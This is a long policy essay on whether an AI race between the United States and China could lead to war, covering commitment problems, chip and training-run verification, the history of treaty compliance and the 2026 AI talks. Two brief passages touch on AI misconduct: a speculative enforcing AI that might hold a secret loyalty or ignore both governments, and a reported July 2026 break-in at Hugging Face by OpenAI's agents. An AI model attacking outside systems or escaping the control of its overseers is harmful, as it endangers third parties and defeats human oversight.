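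If B also loses 10 by fighting, the war is worth 490 to each side and wastes 20. Both would do better under an agreement that gave A 500, if something could make it binding. Once A has received the first 100, it needs a guaranteed 390 of the later 900, or 43 percent, to do as well from peace as from war. B would be willing to sign such an agreement today. But when its AI was ready, B could cut A's share from 390 to 35 and gain 355, and A knows this in advance.

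If war would cost A 300, attacking is worth only 200, and a guaranteed 11 percent of the later prize is enough to keep the peace. A still needs the guarantee because fighting later, at 5 percent odds, would not be worth that cost, so B could safely offer A nothing after the first 100. A would keep the peace without any guarantee only if war cost it more than 400.

A and B could both be democracies. B could also be the United States and A China, which is more likely than the reverse on current figures. Beijing would then have reason to attack, since it could put little trust in Washington's promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before the technology arrives.

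The example makes war look more useful than it may be, because it assumes that the winner takes everything for good. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem. Bombing B's data centres would not remove it, because B would keep its engineers and designs and could rebuild within a few years. A would then face the same choice again. To prevent that, A would have to occupy B or overthrow its government, which would take far more than an air strike.

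### Long futures and nuclear weapons

The table shows the share of the later prize that A would need as a guarantee, after receiving the first 100, if the later prize were 900 or 99,900. In the last two rows, war destroys a fraction of the whole prize, whoever wins.

| What a war now would cost | Later prize of 900 | Later prize of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to A | 43% | 50% |
| 300 to A | 11% | 50% |
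| 60% of the whole prize | 11% | 20% |
| 90% of the whole prize | 0% | 5% |

If war destroys a fixed amount, say 300, the loss is 30% of a prize worth 1,000 but only 0.3% of one worth 100,000. Leaders who believed that AI would decide who controls an enormous future might therefore accept a terrible war, or demand a guaranteed share close to their current chance of winning a war. Powell thinks it is more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of everything, in which case the loss grows with the prize. The right assumption depends on how long the damage would last, since survivors can rebuild cities within decades but human extinction is permanent.

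Most leaders care far more about the next ten years than about the next thousand, which puts them closer to the middle column. A state would also settle for a smaller share if it gained less from each extra unit, as in the argument from satisfiable wants.

Nuclear weapons make attacking now more dangerous, and they might also stop A's position from collapsing later. On the second point, Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even superintelligence could not make it safe to invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at the first attempt, and the attacker could not realistically test it beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into the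 attacker's cities. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it.

If Fearon is right, a 5 percent chance is much too low. If A's chance fell only from 50 to 45 percent, A could secure 395 of the later prize, and peace would be worth 495 to A, slightly more than war.

Aschenbrenner expects the opposite, that AI would find the submarines and shoot down the missiles. Fearon is more convincing, at least for the early years, because a leader who attacked would be risking his own country's cities on an untested plan. But his argument is mainly about invasion. A country could keep its independence through nuclear weapons and still get almost nothing from the new economy, much as North Korea is safe from invasion but very poor. Other countries, such as Taiwan and Brazil, have no nuclear weapons with which to deter an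 attack.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders could attack simply because they wrongly believed a rival was about to gain overwhelming power. He thinks cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations are more likely than open war, since leaders can see how destructive a major war would be. China might not attack at all if it expected to copy American advances quickly and make better use of them.

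### Ways to make a promise hold

To prevent the war in the example, a remedy must either keep A from becoming so weak or make B lose more than 355 by breaking its promise.

One way is to slow the shift in power. Suppose the prize of 1,000 arrives in ten equal stages, and A's chance of winning a war falls by 5 points at each stage, from 50 percent to 5. A again ends up very weak, but B can now prevent a war at every stage by giving A 95 of the first 100, 85 of the second, and less each time after that. A never has a reason to attack, because at each stage B can give it more than it loses from the shift in power.

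This works because little of the prize is left by the time A is weak. If another 9,000 arrived after the tenth stage, A would attack at the start. A slower transition therefore helps governments that care mainly about the coming decades, but it does much less for anyone who thinks nearly all the value comes after the transition. The slower pace is also itself a promise, since whoever is ahead has to keep holding back and could secretly stop.

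Another remedy is to share the source of power. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. With AI, the equivalent would be for the leading country to sell chips to the one falling behind, or for the two to build advanced AI in a joint project. Engineers could encrypt the model and split the key between the two governments, so that the model ran only when both agreed.

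But the government hosting the data centre could suddenly seize it, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal Company from its mostly French and British shareholders in 1956. The host country's scientists would already know how to build the next model. Sharing too much is also dangerous, because the country that was behind might use what it received to take the lead.

B could also leave something valuable in A's hands, as medieval kings sent their sons to live at a rival's court. A would keep the asset if B broke the agreement. In the example, B would have to value the asset at more than 355, over a third of the prize. It should also be worth little to A, or A would be tempted to keep it even if B honored the agreement.

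Holding a government's money abroad has not always been enough to restrain it. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia kept fighting. Today's foreign assets would matter less if AI made the world economy many times larger. Shares in B's own AI companies would grow with the economy, but B's courts and police would decide whether A received a dividend. Once its AI was mature, B might take back whatever it had pledged.

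*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats instead. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Rivals would begin with spying and hidden interference in training runs. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on power supplies or data centres, and finally use missiles. The authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

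If A could stop B's project this way, A's chance of winning would never fall to 5 percent, and it would not need to start a full war. But A has to recognise the dangerous project in time. That is harder than recognising a missile test, because a training run that is about to produce a decisive system may look like any other. B could also hide the work, move it underground or spread it over many sites. Sabotage might start the war it was meant to prevent, especially if B blamed A for an accident. And A would have to be ready to repeat the sabotage whenever B rebuilt.

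In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against other countries' AI-enabled weapons, without racing or restricting progress. Better defences would reduce the harm from falling behind, as nuclear weapons do in Fearon's argument. But China would find it harder to sabotage a better-protected American AI industry, which would make American promises of restraint less believable. Mueller had acknowledged in 2025 that a country cannot maximise its protection and also reassure rivals by staying vulnerable.

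A more speculative remedy is for both governments to train an AI that enforces the agreement. They could inspect its training together and give it control of something both need, such as the access keys to their data centres, so that B could no longer simply change its mind. But the governments would need to be sure that neither had given the AI a secret loyalty, and in 2026 nobody knows how to rule that out. An AI strong enough to punish B might also be strong enough to ignore both governments. And an AI that could be trusted with this job might not exist until after the balance of power had shifted.

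In a simpler version that needs no judgement from the machine, chips would stop working unless both governments renewed a digital licence every month. This would restrain a country only until it could make its own chips that worked without the licence, or remove the licence requirement from the chips it had.

### How to check what a rival is building

Almost all of these remedies require each country to know roughly what the other is doing with AI. Most proposals start with chips, because they are physical objects and only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip to a data centre. They would miss chips sold or smuggled before the system began. They would also need access to China's chip factories, which will matter more as China buys fewer chips abroad.

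Large training runs are hard to hide for now. California's 2025 AI safety law counts a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it. At typical efficiency, a training run of that size would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months and draw some 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but not what the chips are calculating. If better methods cut the required calculations tenfold, the run would need only about 3,200 chips drawing 4.5 megawatts, which would fit inside an ordinary factory.

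A lower limit would catch smaller projects but would mean inspecting many more places. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100 chips, the number in two standard servers.

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, compare electricity use with the declared work and check that nobody had added connections to other sites, but they would learn nothing about undeclared data centres. In China they might also be deceived by local officials who were deceiving Beijing too. Under the 2013–2017 air pollution plan, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city with a favoured AI company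 would have a similar motive to deceive inspectors.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would later pick some chips at random and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the recorded steps produced those fingerprints.

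Such sampling can be very effective. If a developer used 1 percent of its chips for secret work, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one used for that work. But the check covers only declared chips, and it reveals little about what happens after training, when developers can improve a model with better tools or more computing time per task. A developer can also switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to running thousands of AI researchers within a day.

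*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes combining security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and information from people, including whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. The paper adds that most of the technology still has to be built or tested under attack. The human sources would be weakest in China, where they would be most needed, because an engineer who reported a secret project would risk prison, and some engineers already need permission to leave the country.

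### Openness and secrecy

Governments may refuse such checks even when they intend to keep the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn how to attack it. Inspections must therefore be likely enough to catch cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather attack than keep the deal.

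Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a country would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. It would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This is surprisingly hopeful for AI, where the temptation to cheat could be enormous. But no deal is possible when one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow.

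Iraq is their clearest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though he hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors because he believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. American intelligence agencies still presumed he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections, but not their armies or air forces.

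Coe and Vaynman also explain why some activities are easier to inspect than others. Producing the material for nuclear bombs takes a few large plants, but a country could quickly turn that material into weapons at many military bases. Inspectors can therefore police production without seeing many other secrets. By the same logic, an agreement on making AI chips would be much easier to check than one on how countries use them.

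Closed countries have more to lose from inspections. Where the press is free and private companies own the sites, foreigners already know much of what an inspector would see. A government that hides disputes among its officials or the state of its economy has more to protect, and the Party would worry about what inspections might reveal to its own citizens as well as to foreign armies. American companies would object too, since an inspector could learn methods worth billions of dollars.

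In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about limiting AI itself. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's army, whereas AI is used throughout both the army and the economy, and its military and civilian forms look alike. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading countries and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Companies might join for access to government contracts. The cartel could help prevent deception about weapons, but a civilian model that greatly accelerated research could still shift the balance of power.

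Technology might reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. A sealed device could confirm that a training run had stayed within a limit and reveal nothing else about it. But both countries would have to trust the device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Beijing would probably suspect that an American company's monitoring chip was being used for spying, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese one.

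Detecting a violation is also useless if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it then keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. With AI, a response delayed by a few months could come too late to work.

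### Whether a one-party state can bind itself

China's constitution used to limit its president to two terms. In March 2018 the national legislature removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on as president. People who doubt the Party's promises can reasonably ask why a foreign treaty would restrain it more than its own constitution did, when no Chinese court could enforce either one against the Party.

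The other side can answer that elections make promises fragile too, since American presidents have withdrawn from agreements their predecessors signed. The Party does not expect to hand power to an opponent, so it can plan further ahead and has more to lose from a reputation for cheating. It also has members inside the companies that would have to comply. A country can accept outside checks without having independent courts, as China does by letting international inspectors visit some of its civilian nuclear sites.

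In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many authoritarian leaders can make believable threats because senior colleagues would punish them for backing down. Leaders who control those colleagues' careers and safety have less to fear. Her reasoning about threats also applies to promises. Victor Shih describes a Standing Committee before Xi whose members sometimes overruled the general secretary. That committee could have held its leader to an agreement, but by Shih's account today's committee could not.

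Reputation also restrains a government only while others can refuse to deal with it. The Party's long horizon is therefore an advantage in bargaining between close rivals, but it matters very little once one side has a decisive lead. The same is probably true of American courts and elections, which mainly protect Americans.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or domestic unrest can persuade rivals to accept arms control. Countries that had relied on informal understandings may want a lightly monitored agreement as insurance, while those that had expected to be deceived may risk one with strict inspections. Xi is 73 and has named no successor. A change of leader in Beijing might produce an agreement that neither government would sign today, though the new leader would be as free as Xi to abandon it.

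## What agreements with Beijing and Moscow have been worth, up to the AI talks of 2026

Beijing and Moscow have made many agreements with countries that distrusted them. The best-known are mostly the ones that went wrong, so a few famous cases cannot show how often either government cheats. They are better evidence of what makes a promise hold or fail, especially when compared with some promises that Washington made and later dropped.

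### Beijing's promises

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own courts, laws and freedoms for 50 years after Britain handed the territory over in 1997. The declaration also provided for an elected legislature, though it did not guarantee every adult a vote for every seat. Breaches would be easy to see, because Hong Kong had a free press and the British government reported to parliament on the territory every six months. But the two governments named no court to settle disputes and set no penalty for breaking the agreement.

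For years China mostly kept to the declaration. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill, the Hong Kong government withdrew it, and Beijing accepted the defeat. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. In 2020, after months of protests much larger than those of 2003, Beijing imposed a security law itself. Britain has said since March 2021 that China is in continuing breach of the declaration. Beijing replies that Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since 1997, and that national security is always the central government's business.

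The balance of power had changed in the meantime. In 1997 Britain's economy was larger than China's, and Hong Kong's was nearly a fifth the size of the mainland's. By 2020 China's economy was more than five times Britain's, and Hong Kong's was less than 3 percent of the mainland's. Britain offered visas to Hong Kong residents and suspended its extradition treaty, but it could do little else. This looks like an example of the commitment problem. However, the 2019 protests also frightened the Party, which might have reacted in much the same way even if China had still been poor.

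The 2015 accord on commercial hacking had a better start. Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal business secrets for its companies. The accord did not cover ordinary spying. Nobody could inspect for compliance, but security companies that clean up after break-ins could count them. One, FireEye, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The fall began before the accord, so Xi's reorganisation of the army and the American charges against five Chinese army hackers in 2014 may have contributed. Washington had also been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies in the weeks before the two leaders met.

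In late 2018, during a trade war, an official at America's National Security Agency said China was breaking the accord, and prosecutors charged two hackers who they said worked with China's security ministry. Beijing denied it. Some analysts think much of the hacking had moved from the army to the ministry, which was better at hiding it. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo has since accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Even if the accusation is true, it would not prove a breach, because the accord covers only theft that the government commits or knowingly supports.

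In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. Both countries publish trade figures, so anyone could track the purchases month by month. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, did so and found that China bought about 58 percent of the promised total and none of the extra $200 billion.

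The Party had some good excuses for falling short. The pandemic stopped most travel, regulators had grounded Boeing's best-selling aircraft, and Bown himself thought the targets unrealistic. China came closest on farm goods, at 83 percent of the target, and it carried out many lesser-known parts of the deal, such as easing rules that had kept out American meat. Washington had already imposed tariffs on most Chinese goods and did not add new ones over the shortfall. The two governments still make deals of this kind. In September 2026, according to the White House, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

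A less famous case, involving the Montreal Protocol, ended better. That treaty, which protects the ozone layer, had banned production of a gas called CFC-11 worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and researchers later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise to eastern China, where makers of insulating foam were using the gas illegally. Chinese officials said the illegal production they found was too small to explain the measurements. But Beijing inspected factories across the country, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to about their earlier level. Foreigners could detect the gas without entering China, and the Party had no reason to protect the foam makers.

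### Moscow's promises

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union helped write, has banned countries from developing, making or storing germ weapons since 1975. It has no inspections, and a country that suspects another can only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where Moscow has a veto. At about the time the convention took effect, Moscow expanded its germ weapons programme behind a network of civilian drug and vaccine institutes called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme.

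In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, but later Russian governments have retreated from this. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who left, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

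In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, Moscow and Washington agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could visit listed bases at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it. The factory still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the inspectors measured the containers and could X-ray some of them.

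Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia put the missile's range at 480 kilometres, just below the limit, and said American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned weapons. NATO sided with the United States, which left the treaty in 2019. The end of inspections probably made cheating easier, but Russia also had a new motive, because China had never joined the treaty and was building the same kinds of missile.

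Ukraine's experience is a warning to any country that gives up its leverage first. In 1994 it agreed to hand over about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia owed nothing. Ukraine had never controlled the launch codes, so the warheads gave it less leverage than their number suggests, but after the last of them left in 1996 it had nothing comparable to bargain with.

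### Washington's promises

The United States has more often left agreements openly than cheated in secret. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and tore the radar down. In 2002 the United States left the treaty with six months' notice, as its terms allowed, because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

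Six months' notice was ample when a missile system took a decade to build, but in an AI agreement it would be about as long as American models' current lead over Chinese ones.

Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, arguing that the limits expired too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2026 the two countries had been at war. The inspections gave accurate information, but they could not keep Washington in the deal.

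Beijing has its own grievance over American arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint statement of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce these sales gradually. Ten years later it sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and large sales have continued. American officials say the promise always depended on China's peaceful intentions, and Ronald Reagan described it that way in a private memo on the day of the statement. That condition is less explicit in the text Beijing signed. Chinese officials who distrust American promises about AI can cite this case, just as Americans can cite Hong Kong.

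### What made the difference

| Agreement | Could others see a breach? | Could they make it costly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1984 | Yes | Less and less | Beijing mostly kept it for years, then broke it |
| Hacking, 2015 | Partly | Yes, at first | Hacking fell, then returned |
| Trade purchases, 2020 | Yes | Only by risking a new trade war | China missed the targets |
| CFC-11 | Yes, from abroad | Somewhat | Companies cheated, and Beijing stopped them |
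| Germ weapons, 1972 | Hardly | Hardly | Moscow cheated in secret |
| Missiles, 1987 | Yes, until 2001 | Yes | Moscow destroyed its missiles; Russia later cheated, by the American account |
| Iran, 2015 | Yes | Iran could do little to Washington | Washington left |

Inspections mattered most where a government could otherwise have cheated in secret. The Soviet government, which hid a huge germ weapons programme, let American inspectors live outside a missile factory and destroyed the missiles it had promised to. But Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong and Washington's withdrawal from the Iran deal were public, and neither government changed course.

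Leverage therefore explains more of these cases than inspection does. The hacking accord had no inspectors, yet China seems to have limited its hacking while it wanted to avoid sanctions and keep relations calm. After Washington started a trade war anyway, China had less to lose by hacking. Nobody would have such leverage over a government with a decisive advantage.

Both communist parties were least reliable when a promise would have helped their opponents at home. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, Moscow promised to respect freedom of thought and other human rights. Soviet citizens formed groups to monitor compliance, and the security police began arresting the groups' leaders in early 1977. China signed the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has never ratified it. A promise about how the Party would use AI on its own citizens would probably be worth little.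 But Moscow also cheated on germ weapons, which had nothing to do with its hold on power, so a regime may cheat even where its survival is not at stake.

An agreement to limit advanced AI would be closer to the germ weapons ban than to the missile treaty, because the laboratories and computers involved also serve civilian purposes. Agreements on warnings about accidents or on human control of nuclear weapons should be easier to reach, because neither side gains much by cheating on them. The American and Chinese governments have begun with roughly these subjects.

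### AI talks from Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, helped lead the American side. Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks made little progress because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

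That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in similar words. Nobody can check it, since neither country would show foreigners how it launches its missiles. But both leaders had a strong reason to comply, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war without his order. The Party insists on commanding the army, so concern for its own power gives it a reason to keep this promise.

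Broader statements on military AI were harder to agree on. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed principles for military AI at a conference in Seoul, but China declined. At the next such conference, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed.

Before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Singer proposed limiting the AI discussion to how each country tests its models for extreme risks. He thought this had become possible since Geneva because the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests, whose results an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's. He opposed trading "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Fudan University (2026),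 in Shanghai, still judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the summit had made the discussion more pragmatic.

### The Washington summit

On 20 September, four days before Xi visited the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Trade representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

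On the morning of the summit, Trump played down the idea of limits on AI, writing that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, by contrast, said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. Neither leader committed to anything specific in these remarks.

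On 26 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms both. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua called it artificial intelligence throughout.

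Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each would have to tell the other. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement was more precise, requiring immediate notice of any accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon, and advance notice of some missile tests. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why a definition matters. The agents attacked a private company rather than a government, so Washington could reasonably have decided that it did not have to notify Beijing. Beijing could decide the same about an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

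A crisis channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. Beijing has often treated such contacts as a favour it can withdraw when angry. At the Washington summit, the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum might make officers more willing to answer, but it would not force them to.

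The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Shenzhen

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Exchanging test methods could be useful even without trust, because each country could try the other's tests on its own models, though it would not reveal whether the other country was using the tests.

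Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

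Bessent gave more detail on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first commitment is much broader than the second. A drone that picks its own target would break the first, but probably not the second if a person had ordered the operation.

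Existing policies leave room for such weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves each shot. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once they had started. Both governments could therefore say that humans were in charge while leaving many decisions to software.

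The Chinese account of the meeting is more cautious. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report on Guangming Online, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's view and does not say that Trump agreed. It mentions an agreement to draw up a plan for stable relations, but not "minimum guardrails" or a rule on military AI.

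| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Regular dialogue (September 2026) | Agreed, on "super intelligence" | Agreed, on "artificial intelligence" |
| Channel for incidents (September 2026) | Agreed | Agreed |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Agreed, according to Trump | Not in the summary of the meeting |
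| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Only Xi's general call for human control |

Despite the omission, Bessent may still have described a real agreement. Xi's words are compatible with it, and Chinese summaries of such meetings are often brief. But Beijing did publish the nuclear commitment in 2024, which makes its silence this time more noticeable. It could later say truthfully that its published account contained no such promise. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

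### What the governments left out

The talks have produced no binding limit on AI, no means of verification and no change to chip controls. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

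China has taken this position for several years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, gave the United Nations a central role, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The country that is behind has most to gain from rules that slow the leader or share its knowledge, so self-interest may explain much of Xi's enthusiasm, and it may equally explain Trump's opposition. A better test of Beijing's sincerity would be an offer to let foreigners inspect its largest data centres in exchange for the same access abroad. Its published account of Shenzhen contains no such offer.

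Leaving out chips made the talks easier but removed the most obvious thing Washington could trade. That may matter less than it seems, since Bessent noted that China has ordered few of the H200 chips Washington already lets it buy. Beijing may not give up much for more H200s, although it might for better chips or the machines that make them.

The new arrangements depend heavily on two men. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as he and Xi were in charge. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and his term ends in January 2029. The trade truce expires sooner, on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could write down what the guardrails are and both publish the same text.

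## How authoritarian governments met print, telegraph, radio and television

Whether AI keeps regimes in power depends partly on how it affects information, and rulers have faced that problem with every new medium since the printing press. They have had four main responses: ban the medium, license it, use it themselves, or allow it and manage its effects. Most governments have combined these and changed the mix as they learned what the medium did.

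### Print in the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, but no press in the Ottoman Empire produced a book in Ottoman Turkish until 1729. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal had opened a press in Istanbul, the capital, in 1493, and Armenians had one by the 1560s, though neither group printed in the Arabic script that Turkish then used.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, attribute the Ottoman delay in adopting the printing press to the sultans' dependence on religious scholars. The scholars taught largely by word of mouth, preached the Friday sermon in the sultan's name and ruled on which taxes were lawful. People who accepted the scholars' authority paid taxes more willingly. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, much as printed pamphlets helped Protestants undermine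 the Catholic Church.

In their model, a new technology enlarges the economy but can also change the share of it that the ruler can collect. Suppose the economy produces 100 and the sultan collects 20. A free press raises output to 110 but weakens the preachers, so he can collect only 17 percent, or 18.7. He is better off without the press, even though it makes the country richer. He would allow it only if his share stayed above about 18.2 percent. Licensing might suit him even better than a ban, if he could permit the uses that raise output and forbid those that weaken the preachers.

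The same model explains why the sultans adopted guns so quickly. Their infantry began using firearms within a few decades of first encountering them in the 1380s, and guns helped the sultan collect taxes as well as win wars. European kings had less to fear from printing because they already relied less on the Church. They also competed with one another, so a printer in trouble with one prince could move to another's territory.

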